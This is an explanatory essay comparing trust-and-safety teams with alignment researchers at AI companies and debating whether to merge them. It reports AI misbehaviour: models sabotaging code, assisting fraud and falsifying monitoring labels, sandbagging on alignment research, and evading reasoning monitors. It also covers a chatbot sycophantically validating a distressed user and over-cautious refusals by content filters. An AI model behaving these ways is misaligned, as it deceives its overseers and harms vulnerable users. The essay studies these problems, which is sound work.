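# Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers inside AI companies: how they differ and whether they belong together

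## What trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers do

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, employ two groups to keep those models from doing harm. Trust-and-safety staff write and enforce the rules on what people may do with the product, and they respond when someone abuses it or gets hurt. Alignment researchers do technical work to make the model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and they look for methods that will still work on systems more capable than people. Trust-and-safety staff come mostly from internet platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, while alignment researchers come mostly from machine learning and mathematics. Many alignment researchers took the job because they fear that AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

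Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers both call their subject "safety", and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind they work on the same models. People in the field disagree about whether the two groups belong in one organisation, and much of the disagreement depends on what each group does day to day.

### Trust and safety

The term "trust and safety" is more than twenty years old. eBay had one of the first trust-and-safety teams, and "trust" there meant whether a buyer could rely on a seller, as David Sullivan explained to Tews (2026) in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*. Sullivan directs the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, a consortium of technology companies that published a glossary of the field's terms in 2023. The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) reprints the Partnership's definition of the field as the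 practices that digital services use to "manage content- and conduct-related risks to users and others", curb technology-enabled abuse, defend users' rights, and protect brand safety, which mostly means keeping advertisers' names away from objectionable material. Because the definition includes users' rights, a team can fail by deleting too much as well as too little.

Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan explain in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* that the glossary records how practitioners use each term rather than what it ought to mean. During the public consultation, CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression, objected that trust and safety is not an academic discipline, only a way of grouping certain practices inside private companies. That seems a fair account of where it came from. The practices gained some formal standing in June 2025, when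 the Partnership's framework became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025).

The daily work starts with rules, and the Atlantic Council reports that companies typically write each policy twice, once in general terms for the public and once in detail for the people who enforce it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a team called Safeguards drafts the usage policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the team then asks outside experts on subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health to try prompts that might expose a gap. Before the 2024 US election, one such exercise examined when Claude might give outdated information, and the company added a banner that pointed users to a reliable source on voting. The rules keep changing because products and abusers both change, and one professional told Shulruff and Menking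 (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, that "the project can never be finished".

No company can have staff read every conversation, so software does the first pass. A classifier is a model that sorts text or images into categories, such as "probable malware request" and "harmless". Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation. When one flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Staff also look at patterns of violations and may warn the user or close the account. An older technique for images of child sexual abuse, hash matching, compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a database of known material. It cannot catch a newly generated image because no fingerprint exists yet, as Stamos (2026) points out in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and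 Safety*, a lecture for Stanford's trust-and-safety course.

Trust-and-safety staff measure a classifier's mistakes using recall, the share of real cases it catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. High precision is hard to achieve when the harm is rare. Suppose that in a hypothetical million conversations, 100 involve a real emergency, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Someone has to decide whether to hire reviewers for all those flags, raise the threshold and miss more emergencies, or automate a response mild enough that a false alarm does little damage.

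Users can appeal a ban. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Appeals stayed at around 3.5 per cent of bans, but reversals rose from about 3 per cent of appeals to about 11 per cent, which could reflect more mistaken bans or more generous reviewers.

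Some abuse requires an investigator. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the usual sequence: staff notice suspicious activity, work out what the person was doing and how, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve classifiers and policies. They may also share the findings with governments and other organisations that track threats. Police and courts also demand user data, and Anthropic sorts these demands into requests for content (such as a user's prompts), requests for other records, and emergency requests. It received none of these in the first half of 2025. At large platforms a dedicated team answers such requests, and Stamos gives the same team the job of working with partners to help people in crisis.

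Boucher, who came to the subject through platform work, says trust-and-safety people read and answer emails about actual problems, then act on them. Their training varies widely. Of the 47 professionals Shulruff and Menking interviewed, 27 mentioned what they had studied. Eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. The most common reason they gave for doing the work was a wish to protect people.

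### Alignment research

Developers shape a large language model's behaviour through training rather than programming it line by line. The model first learns to predict text, and then further training rewards some responses over others. It ends up with whatever habits earned reward, and these may differ from the habits its developers wanted. Alignment researchers study this problem, called misalignment, which Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) summarises as the AI taking action its programmers did not intend.

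Some researchers change how models are trained. OpenAI advertises a research post whose duties include "confession-style training objectives". In this approach, the model answers a question and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The training rewards the report for honesty alone, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the model's reward. The researcher then has to find out whether the honesty carries over to situations outside the training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a different experiment, from July 2026, on confining knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses to particular modules of a model, which developers can then switch on or off.

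The second concern is oversight, or how people can check a model's work when there is too much to read or it is too difficult to judge. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI recruits researchers to study how far such monitoring works and to turn the findings into methods that can be used in real training runs. Other researchers test the monitors by trying to evade them. In May 2026, Anthropic published SLEIGHT-Bench, a benchmark of transcripts that exploit monitors' blind spots. A study the following month examined "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability, using the example of a model that sandbags on alignment research.

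The third line of research, interpretability, studies what happens inside a model. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading them. Researchers instead record the model's internal activity as it processes text and look for patterns that accompany some behaviour, such as deception. They then suppress or strengthen a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. If the behaviour disappears when they suppress the pattern, they have some evidence that the pattern helps cause it, which correlation alone would not give them.

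In all three, the researchers want to know whether a method will last. The OpenAI researcher would study how alignment techniques fare as models become more capable, tasks get longer and adversaries push harder. OpenAI also wants publishable papers and plans to use successful techniques in its own training. This work leads to findings or changes to the next model, whereas a trust-and-safety shift leads to decisions about particular people and accounts. The qualifications therefore differ too. For a related role on oversight, OpenAI wants hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models.

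### Two threat models

A threat model is a description of who or what might cause harm, how, and how bad it could be. Google DeepMind (2025) sorts the risks of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many systems with no single one at fault. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment. PM Global's *Google DeepMinds Responsible Path to AGI* summarises the adversary as the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Trust and safety developed mainly to address misuse, and alignment research to address misalignment. Their other differences largely follow from this.

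| | Trust and safety | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | A person, such as a fraudster, stalker or hacker | The model, if it pursues something its developers did not intend |
| How often does harm occur? | Daily, in large numbers | Small failures are common; the feared catastrophe has not happened |
| Can people see it and repair it afterwards? | Usually, through reports, bans and appeals | Perhaps not: a capable model might conceal it, and loss of control might be permanent |
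| What counts as success? | Less abuse, few wrongful bans, users who feel safe | Good reason to think a model will behave as intended where nobody can check |

The second row affects which methods each group can use. A team that handles thousands of cases a week can sample them, count errors and see whether last month's change helped. Counting works badly for events that are very rare or have never occurred. If a test runs *n* times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million runs without a failure, and the result holds only if the tests resemble real use. They don't if the model can distinguish them from real use. This is why alignment researchers put so much effort into provoking failures and studying how they arise.

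The two jobs differ less sharply than a table makes it look. Trust-and-safety teams deal with harm that nobody can repair, including suicide and the abuse of children. Some of the threats they handle don't come from malicious people. One person Shulruff and Menking interviewed spoke of protecting users from other people, from themselves, from the company and from the government. Alignment researchers now study observed failures as well as hypothetical ones. In July 2026 Anthropic presented case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI.

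Some people on the alignment side distinguish their work sharply from trust and safety. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he explained that the name meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. On the platform side, the distinction is becoming less clear. Trust-and-safety courses teach students to analyse abuse in terms of the actors, their behaviour and the content they produce. Stamos now adds that with generative AI the actor "may be the AI system itself, not just the user".

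### One conversation, two readings

In this invented case, each of the two threat models covers part of a single problem. A recently divorced user who sleeps badly starts talking to a chatbot most nights. In the first week, the user complains about a brother, and the chatbot agrees that the brother has been selfish. By the third week, the user has given up on friends too, and the chatbot praises this as self-knowledge. In the fifth week, the user writes that nobody would notice their absence. The chatbot replies warmly that the feeling makes sense and asks to hear more.

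A trust-and-safety specialist sees a person at risk and a missing escalation rule. The danger lies in the five weeks of messages taken together. No single message states an intention to self-harm, so a classifier that reads them one at a time may never flag any. Anthropic watches for cyber misuse and for abuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer by summarizing individual interactions, then examining the summaries for concerns about the whole account. The same technique might detect this case. The team would then need a rule for when the product shows a crisis line, whether and how soon a human may read the conversation, and whether the answers change if the user is sixteen. The profession has experience with these questions, and Stanford's *Free Trust and Safety Teaching Resources* include a recorded lecture on suicide and self-harm among the core modules. A competent team could write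 a first version of the rule within days and then check a sample of cases to see whether it works.

An alignment researcher reading the same transcript notices the chatbot's agreement with the user. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it probably comes from training. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of replies, build a "reward model" that predicts which reply people will prefer, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Suppose the predicted score of a reply is *q* + *b*·*a*, where *q* is its quality, *a* is how far it agrees with the user, and *b* is the raters' fondness for agreement. If *b* is even slightly above zero, training increases agreement wherever doing so reduces quality only slightly. Raters who judge one reply at a time never see week five, so the score doesn't penalize agreement that builds up slowly.

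The researcher also sees the distressed user's case as evidence of a wider problem. A company may ask a later, stronger model to review code or judge whether the next model is safe to release. If that model has learned to please whoever is asking, its approval is unreliable, and the people who depend on it may not find out. The researcher would retrain the current model on corrected ratings, test whether the change holds over long conversations and in settings with no emotional content, and perhaps look for the internal pattern associated with flattery. This work could take months and might result in a paper.

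Neither repair replaces the other. A crisis line in week five does not help the many users whom the chatbot flatters into smaller mistakes and who never come near the threshold. People in crisis will still use a less sycophantic model, and someone has to decide beforehand what happens then. The two are linked in practice. Safeguards staff at Anthropic work with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, and pass what they learn to the teams that train Claude. When their tests turn up harmful replies, they can also work with those teams to change the reward model, so an observation about one kind of user can change how the model behaves for everyone.

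### The teams in between

Several teams fit neither description. Preparedness teams test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks, and decide what protections those capabilities require. Some of this testing measures "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Like trust-and-safety staff, these teams worry about human attackers, but they focus on harm on the scale that concerns alignment researchers.

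Safeguards are the policies, filters, monitoring and account enforcement that surround a model once it is in use. Anthropic's Safeguards team does most of what a platform would call trust and safety, and it also tests for uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Model policy is a newer specialism. A usage policy forbids customers from asking for malware, for example, while a model policy covers how the model should reply if they ask anyway. Developers use model policies in training and testing, and writing one takes the judgement of a content-policy manager and some understanding of how training works. Google DeepMind prefers the word "responsibility" and publishes its safety work under the heading "Responsibility & Safety".

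A single company can have many such teams. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) listed OpenAI's as Alignment, Preparedness, Model Policy and a Safety Systems group with units for interpretability, robustness and oversight, along with two bodies that advise or supervise. The names change with each reorganisation. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes alignment and safety research as "the shared work of many teams". Anthropic divides the field differently. Its Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science team investigate future risks, while Safeguards tests policies with outside experts.

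AI companies employed alignment researchers first, then added trust-and-safety staff as they expanded from research into selling products. OpenAI had a safety research team years before it had a mass product, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety research as a central purpose. A laboratory that produces only papers has few users to protect or ban. That changed after OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, and its rivals followed with their own chatbots. With millions of customers, the companies faced the fraud, spam, harassment and personal crises that platforms had been dealing with for two decades, so they hired people with experience of these problems. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, had earlier built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase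 and worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to the RSA Conference's profile, *Jacob Klein*.

### AI ethics and AI safety

The divide between trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers is easy to confuse with the better-known dispute between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which is a split among researchers. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace AI safety as a field to the mid-2010s, when it formed around alignment and drew on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about threats to human existence. AI ethics came out of a longer tradition of studying how algorithms affect society, and grew as deployed systems caused documented harms. It focuses on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and gives particular weight to the communities harmed.

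Trust-and-safety staff share AI ethicists' attention to present harm, and some people belong to both groups, but the occupations differ. AI ethics is a body of scholarship, much of which criticises technology companies. Trust and safety grew out of spam and fraud control, and its practitioners apply a company's rules on its behalf and protect its brand, among other things.

Studies of the split between AI ethics and AI safety scholars mostly leave out trust-and-safety staff. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who described their work as relevant to AI safety and ethics research, and sorted them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative specialisms. About 71 per cent worked in universities. Someone who reviews appeals against account bans doesn't clearly fit any of these specialisms, so findings about how ethics and safety scholars treat one another are at best indirect evidence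 about colleagues inside an AI company.

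## The case for keeping the two groups apart

Many alignment researchers do not want their work confused with trust and safety, and some would keep the two groups in separate teams. They give four reasons: the technical problems differ, the shared word "safety" misleads the public and the staff, urgent product work crowds out slow research, and a merged team would hire people with the wrong skills. The confusion over "safety" justifies only a change in terminology. The effects on research time and hiring are better reasons for separate teams, or at least for separate budgets and interviewers. The technical differences justify a separate team for only part of alignment research.

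### Christiano's fear of a backlash

The best-known statement of the view is *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022), published two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human preferences. He wrote that the main reason for working on alignment was the chance of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20 per cent.

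A company can use the same training techniques to make a chatbot honest or to stop it discussing sex and politics. Christiano feared that companies would use them to build extremely cautious products and present those products as alignment's great successes. People irritated by the products would conclude that alignment meant "making AI systems inoffensive", and might oppose the research meant to prevent a catastrophe.

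He did not object to research on existing models. These models already do things their designers didn't want, so researchers can try out methods on them. He was especially interested in training models to be honest, which will matter more when people can no longer check a model's claims. As a researcher, he did not take a side on what chatbots should be allowed to say. If alignment succeeded, developers could make different choices, customers could pick the product they liked, and legislators could set limits. The only decision he wanted to influence was whether companies deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

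The post therefore separates a technique from the company policies it can serve, and doesn't discuss departments. A company could follow all of the post's advice with both groups under one manager, as long as it didn't describe its content rules as alignment. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the message but found the title misleading because it suggested that alignment had little to do with present problems. Nanda wanted the two communities to collaborate more. Casper replied in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* that dismissing near-term work was the more likely cause of a backlash.

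One commenter under the post pointed to Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a sign of the backlash. Stability AI had retrained the image generator on a dataset without sexual content. The filter apparently removed many ordinary pictures of people too, and the new model drew people less well. Users were angry, and the commenter knew of at least one who had bought a machine with four high-end chips to train a model without the restrictions. This is decent evidence that people resent a restrictive product and will try to get round it. It is weaker evidence for what Christiano feared, since these users were angry at a company and its filter rather than at alignment research.

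Another commenter argued that customers with a real choice of products would have no reason to revolt. The commenter said a backlash would come only if a few companies dominated the market, and that it might then be reasonable, because a technique that makes AI obey its designer also gives the designer more power. Christiano answered that people get angry about many products they never use, and that anyone who dislikes how AI empowers their opponents should resist AI development itself instead of hoping that nobody can control it. That answer explains why worse alignment wouldn't help the critics, but it doesn't show that they are confused, because a person can understand the difference between alignment and content policy and still object to giving AI companies more control.

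### Reactors and moderation

Ilya Sutskever said his new company meant safety in the nuclear sense, not as in trust and safety. In *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he had already likened alignment to building a nuclear reactor that won't melt down even in an earthquake. AIwire (2024) reported that he wanted to engineer safety into the AI system itself rather than add guardrails afterward. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*, he said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should at minimum not harm humanity on a large scale, and that its other values came after that.

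A moderation team tries to reduce daily abuse, while a reactor designer has to rule out an irreversible accident. GZERO Media asked whether a system would still be safe if it perpetuated racial bias, made up answers or deceived its users. Sutskever could reply that he had ranked the goals without dismissing any. But deception concerns both groups, because a chatbot that deceives a customer about a refund may have the same fault that alignment researchers fear in a much more capable system.

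*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) gives more detailed reasons why the methods might have to differ. The post criticizes AI companies for now using "alignment" to mean getting a model to do roughly what people ask, when the word originally meant building minds that would still be safe if they became far more capable than humans. Ordinary experiments depend on conditions that scientists rarely think about: the experimenter can repeat a test without risking the world, the subject isn't faking the data, and nobody has designed the results to persuade the experimenter. All of these could fail with a superhuman system that understood it was in an experiment.

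Some alignment researchers use self-driving cars to show how much safety problems can differ. When a car misjudges a pedestrian, engineers can compare its sensor recordings with what was in the road. But a model might learn to answer every question by predicting what a human would say instead of working out what is true. The two methods give nearly the same answers to questions people can check, so ordinary tests can't show which one the model uses. The answers diverge on questions that are too hard for people to check, and by the time the model is asked those, it may be advising people on decisions they can't reverse. A car maker has little reason to fund research on this problem and many more pressing faults to fix.

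*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* raises the nearest objection, which is that methods with no sign of success on current models probably won't work on future ones. That is a good reason to try every method on current models, as most alignment researchers do, but it doesn't show that success on current models is enough. For example, having experts check a sample of answers may work very well until the model's answers go beyond what the experts know.

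A commenter under *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* asked for evidence that today's methods would fail to carry over to superintelligence, suggesting that each generation of models might follow its developer's principles more closely than the last. The post's author conceded that explaining why each method would break down would take a separate post. Someone else replied that companies ought to prove their systems safe before going ahead. That seems right as a rule for releasing models, but it doesn't settle whether today's methods will carry over.

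Christiano's procedure for judging a model shows where the two kinds of work separate. When a reader asked how he would decide whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a significant risk of killing everyone, he said he would first test whether the model could take over if it tried. If it might be able to, he would ask whether its training could plausibly lead it to try, and if so, he would expect the developer to produce evidence that it wouldn't try. He thought GPT-4 passed at the first step because it wasn't capable enough to take over. That step is close to preparedness testing, while the later steps require a theory of how training shapes a model's goals.

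The technical argument therefore supports a separate team for research on failures that testers can't observe in today's products. Few people do that research. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* estimates that only tens of people worldwide work on what it considers the main obstacles. Many more study sycophancy, deception or monitoring in current chatbots, and the argument gives little reason to put them on a separate team, because they study the product itself.

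### One word for two jobs

Three months before Christiano's post, Yitz (2022), in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, complained about text and image generators that refuse fairly innocent requests in the name of safety. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Yitz suspected that companies mostly wanted to protect themselves from liability, since a company that thought a capability was really dangerous would not release the model, let alone publish enough detail for others to copy it within months.

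Yitz compared the result to the "hygiene theatre" of the Covid-19 pandemic, visible precautions that did little good and cost public health institutions some credibility. Users who think a company is using "safety" as an excuse may stop listening when someone uses the same word about extinction. A filter can also hide a fault from the people who ought to fix it. If it blocks a harmful image after the model generates it, the user doesn't see it, but the model is just as likely to generate another. Yitz advised companies to admit when they were blocking something for fear of a lawsuit, and to use different terms for reducing bias and reducing the risk of extinction.

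The evidence for damage was weak. Yitz quoted a handful of tweets found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Commenters pointed out that none had reached a thousand likes and that opposite opinions were just as easy to find. One asked for an example of an influential person who understood both fields, disliked content moderation, sympathised with research on extinction risk, and still confused the two, but nobody named one.

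Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, used separate names for existential risk and for trust and safety, and opposed both. His October 2023 manifesto blamed a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed both terms among the campaign's names. Alex Stamos and Evelyn Douek read the passage aloud with some amusement in Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 10/23*. Better vocabulary would not have changed Andreessen's position, because he objected to anything that might slow the technology down.

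The word "safety" has probably caused more confusion among people in the field. A forum regular commented under Yitz's post that they had only recently learned that platforms already used "trust and safety" for dealing with things like pornography and racism. They thought alignment researchers should stop using plain "safety" for existential risk because an industry was already using the word. A commenter under *Safety isn't safety without a social model* similarly calls the attempt to reserve "AI safety" for existential risk "a bit doomed", because people who work on any sort of safety in AI will naturally use the phrase.

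Switching to "alignment" hasn't solved this. One commenter under *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* had tried to keep the meaning of "alignment" from loosening, and found it hopeless because so many people had an incentive to water it down. The post now suggests two more terms, "local" alignment for good behaviour within a known range of conditions and "asymptotic" alignment for growing confidence in the system as it does more work. The distinction is useful, but a company that profits from calling its product aligned can adopt the new terms just as easily.

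Some people in the field think safety staff at OpenAI blurred the line between protecting the brand and preventing extinction partly on purpose, because it gained them influence inside the company. These critics name nobody and provide no documents. Others offer a kinder explanation, that researchers can't experiment on a catastrophe, so they test something smaller and mention the catastrophe when they explain why the work matters. Still others say that the people who do the detailed content work at AI companies are mostly not the people who worry about extinction, although the second group developed some of the training methods that content work relies on.

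If the accusation is true, the shared word has helped alignment researchers, and they might lose some of the influence it gave them if they stopped using it. This may be one reason a change that many of them recommend has been slow to happen. In any case, confusion over a word is a reason to choose better words. Separating the departments would not necessarily end the confusion, because both could still call their work "safety".

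### Product work under another name

Researchers can also be mistaken about their own work. In 2026, some critics inside the field described what they call the projection problem, in which somebody applies a research plan about superintelligent AI to today's language models. They think this leads to two mistakes.

Critics say that alignment researchers can read too much into an experiment. For example, a researcher gives a model two conflicting goals, the model deceives someone to achieve one of them, and the researcher reports an early sign of hidden aims. The critics see a model that reasoned its way through a badly specified scenario, after training that had never settled what it should do in such a conflict. They point out that models also write fluently about spiritual oneness, and nobody takes this as evidence that future AI will be religious. This criticism has lost some of its force,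 because the sabotage in Anthropic's July 2026 case studies goes well beyond writing about deception. The critics can still fairly ask whether a lasting aim or a gap in training explains such behaviour, because the two need different fixes.

The other mistake is in choosing what to work on. A researcher believes that extinction is the most important risk, infers that alignment is the most important work, and decides to practise on current systems. Each step is reasonable, but the researcher may end up running evaluations, attacking models to find their weaknesses and building monitors, all of which a company needs before it can sell the model. The critics compare this to charities paying researchers to prevent a disaster caused by runaway autonomous vehicles. If the researchers spend their time making current vehicles safer, their work is useful, but its main effect may be that more people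 buy one.

How much this matters depends on what the company would have done without these researchers. If it would have paid someone else to do nine-tenths of the work, a researcher who spends a year on it adds about five weeks of work. The critics therefore want charitable money to go to research with no commercial sponsor, and they want researchers to check regularly whether they are working on the problem they think they are.

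People who care most about present harms have made a similar complaint. The Reboot essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that alignment research is poorly equipped to address the concrete suffering AI may cause and mostly solves the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". Both groups of critics suspect that the research benefits the product, but they disagree about who loses out.

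One piece of work can improve both product safety and the safety of future models, as research on sycophancy may. The critics accept that product safety is worth doing, but would answer that the benefit for future models needs an argument in each case. Their concern doesn't support separating alignment researchers from trust-and-safety staff, because an alignment team could drift into product work even if it had its own floor and budget and no contact with content moderators.

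### Urgent work and slow work

In a merged team, urgent incidents can crowd out research. A team of ten that gets four incidents a week, each occupying one person for two weeks, would have only two people left for research. If incidents rose to five a week, it would have none. This could happen without the manager ever deciding that the research was unimportant, because a user in danger needs an answer the same day and a study of how to supervise future models can always be postponed.

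This is the best argument for separate teams, and Sutskever took it further than anyone. His company, Safe Superintelligence, promised on its website to have "one goal and one product" (Fortune, 2025). It would release nothing before superintelligence, which he told Bloomberg would keep it "fully insulated" from the pressures of running a complicated product in a competitive race (GZERO Media). Without customers, it would have no customer incidents to handle. OpenAI and Anthropic can't copy that, but they can give some researchers a manager who isn't responsible for incidents.

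OpenAI had already tried something like this with its "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which worked on keeping very capable AI aligned with human values. Both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike said he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders and accused them of neglecting safety, Fortune reports. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Bloomberg that the dispute was between people like Sutskever, who wanted significant resources for safety, and people interested in profits, who didn't (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

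These complaints support the general idea that work with a commercial deadline pushes out work without one. They do not show trust-and-safety staff taking anything from alignment researchers. In Leike's and Hinton's accounts, the competition came from company leaders and their commercial priorities, which might squeeze trust and safety just as hard. Having a separate team didn't save superalignment either, once its leaders had gone. (Whether the two concerns compete for the public's attention is another matter, which researchers have tested in experiments.)

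Splitting the team gives researchers modest protection beyond what a reserved research budget would provide. In the imaginary team of ten, the company could keep the groups together, reserve four posts for research and hire more people when incidents increased. But the manager guarding those four posts would also have to explain to executives why incidents were piling up, and in a bad week could be tempted to move researchers onto them. With two managers, one would have to ask the other for help, and somebody senior would probably hear about it. This protects research only if senior people want it done.

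### Hiring for the wrong skills

The last argument is that a manager who recruits for both kinds of work from one pool of applicants will tend to choose people whose results will be visible by the end of the quarter. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* lists reasons why companies find product work easier to staff. It is close to machine learning, which they already know how to assess. Experiments give quick results, progress makes the product more useful, and funders can count on publishable findings. The theoretical work that the post describes as essential is closer to philosophy and mathematics, where even specialists disagree about what counts as progress.

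In that version, the theorists lose their places to other machine-learning researchers, not to trust-and-safety staff. The argument also applies to a merger with trust and safety, but there either group could lose places. If a merged team required everyone to have the hands-on experience with large models that OpenAI wants for oversight work, it would turn away many good investigators and policy writers. Requiring years of handling abuse cases would instead exclude nearly every alignment researcher.

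A merged team can set different hiring requirements for each group, as hospitals do for surgeons and pharmacists. This answers most of the hiring argument against merging, provided that people who know each job conduct the interviews and judge the work afterwards. The head of the department would still decide how many posts each group gets, and would probably have come from one of the two professions and find its needs easier to understand. The hiring argument therefore supports separate interviewers and a separate allowance of posts, which a company could arrange with or without separate departments.

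Some people who want alignment kept apart from content moderation would also recruit more information-security specialists and fewer machine-learning PhDs to work on alignment, because security specialists are used to planning against an intelligent opponent. A commenter on Yitz's post made the related point that with advanced AI, the adversary is already inside the system. But if alignment teams lack experience with opponents who adapt, trust-and-safety investigators have it too, from years of pursuing fraudsters who change their methods after every ban.

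## The case that alignment researchers neglect trust-and-safety expertise

Many trust-and-safety practitioners think AI companies ignored a field that had been working on similar problems for twenty years. They say the companies built their safety work around mathematics and people with doctorates, then had to rediscover things that any experienced platform employee could have told them. The complaint is largely right about what happens once a model has users, but it is weaker as a criticism of research on models that might hide their faults. AI companies also did consult some practitioners. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety when it launched ChatGPT, had helped write Facebook's earliest content policies.

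### A field built on mathematics

Boucher was responding to a LessWrong article about how people get into AI safety research. All the researchers in it had studied STEM subjects, and almost all had at least started a PhD. Boucher noticed that the word "ethics" appeared only once. The article also said that some idea of what "good" means for a society "would be helpful" to technical researchers. This astonished him, because he had assumed that understanding this was their whole job. He thought mathematical training was useful but not enough on its own.

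His explanation was that few people in AI safety had worked on a platform, so they didn't know that trust and safety was already a well-defined field. He added that trust-and-safety staff often help train classifiers for spam and abuse, but he had almost never seen anyone call them AI safety professionals.

One article is thin evidence about a whole field, and Boucher admits he can't see how researchers apply mathematics to safety. Some of their work, such as interpretability, does depend on mathematics, and years of answering users' emails would not help much with it. His complaint is stronger when people with the same narrow training decide how a chatbot should treat someone in distress.

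People who have worked in both settings make similar observations. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team recalls in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that the job felt like going through fifteen years of moderation decisions at high speed. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok before becoming a research fellow at the French Center for AI Safety, writes in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that the two communities mostly hold parallel conversations. Stamos tells his Stanford students in *AI Safety Part I* (2026) that trust-and-safety people have decades of experience with problems the AI safety field is "just discovering".

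The most concrete example comes from a 2024 session on the divide at TrustCon, the profession's annual conference. Willner said there that the two communities had grown closer but significant gaps remained. Callegari (2024) writes in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety* that a team assembling training data may not know the established procedures for handling illegal content. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal in nearly every country, so a researcher who finds some in a dataset and copies them to a colleague may be committing a crime.

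David Sullivan of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership makes the milder complaint that AI companies have the right people but keep them apart. The host of *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), a podcast on AI and law, asked Sullivan what he would tell Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sullivan said that the people working on catastrophic risk, on bias and accountability, and on trust and safety were not talking to each other or getting enough attention when companies made policy. He gave no example from inside a company.

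The neglect has exceptions. Vykhrest says that OpenAI and Anthropic already have specialists in social harms on their safety teams. Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard spent a week on content moderation, including a guest lecture from a member of OpenAI's product policy staff, which Yang and Crosier Samuel describe in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies*. The Integrity Institute, a professional body for platform safety workers, invited Willner and an OpenAI safety researcher onto its podcast together. Its director concluded in *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* that alignment was "also integrity work", because it involves trade-offs and incentives.

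The practitioners also overstate how established their profession was. The Trust and Safety Professional Association estimates that more than 100,000 people work in the field (Blackwell 2025, *Content Moderation Futures*). But the association was founded in 2020, the field's academic journal in 2021 and TrustCon in 2022, all after OpenAI. Shulruff and Menking doubt that trust and safety is a profession yet, because it requires no particular degree, training or licence. An alignment researcher looking for a trust-and-safety textbook in 2019 would have had trouble finding one. Most of the knowledge was in the heads of people at large platforms, many of whom had signed agreements not to discuss their work.

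### People adapt to every rule

Trust-and-safety practitioners expect any rule to change the behaviour of the people it is meant to stop. According to the Forum AI essay, platforms first built classifiers to detect forbidden words and images, and users responded by misspelling slurs, putting text inside pictures and switching to code words that changed every week. Safety teams then paid more attention to behaviour. A misinformation classifier might give little weight to a post's content and instead measure how quickly, and in what pattern, accounts reshared it. A propagandist can reword a post in seconds but would find it harder to disguise hundreds of accounts sharing it at once.

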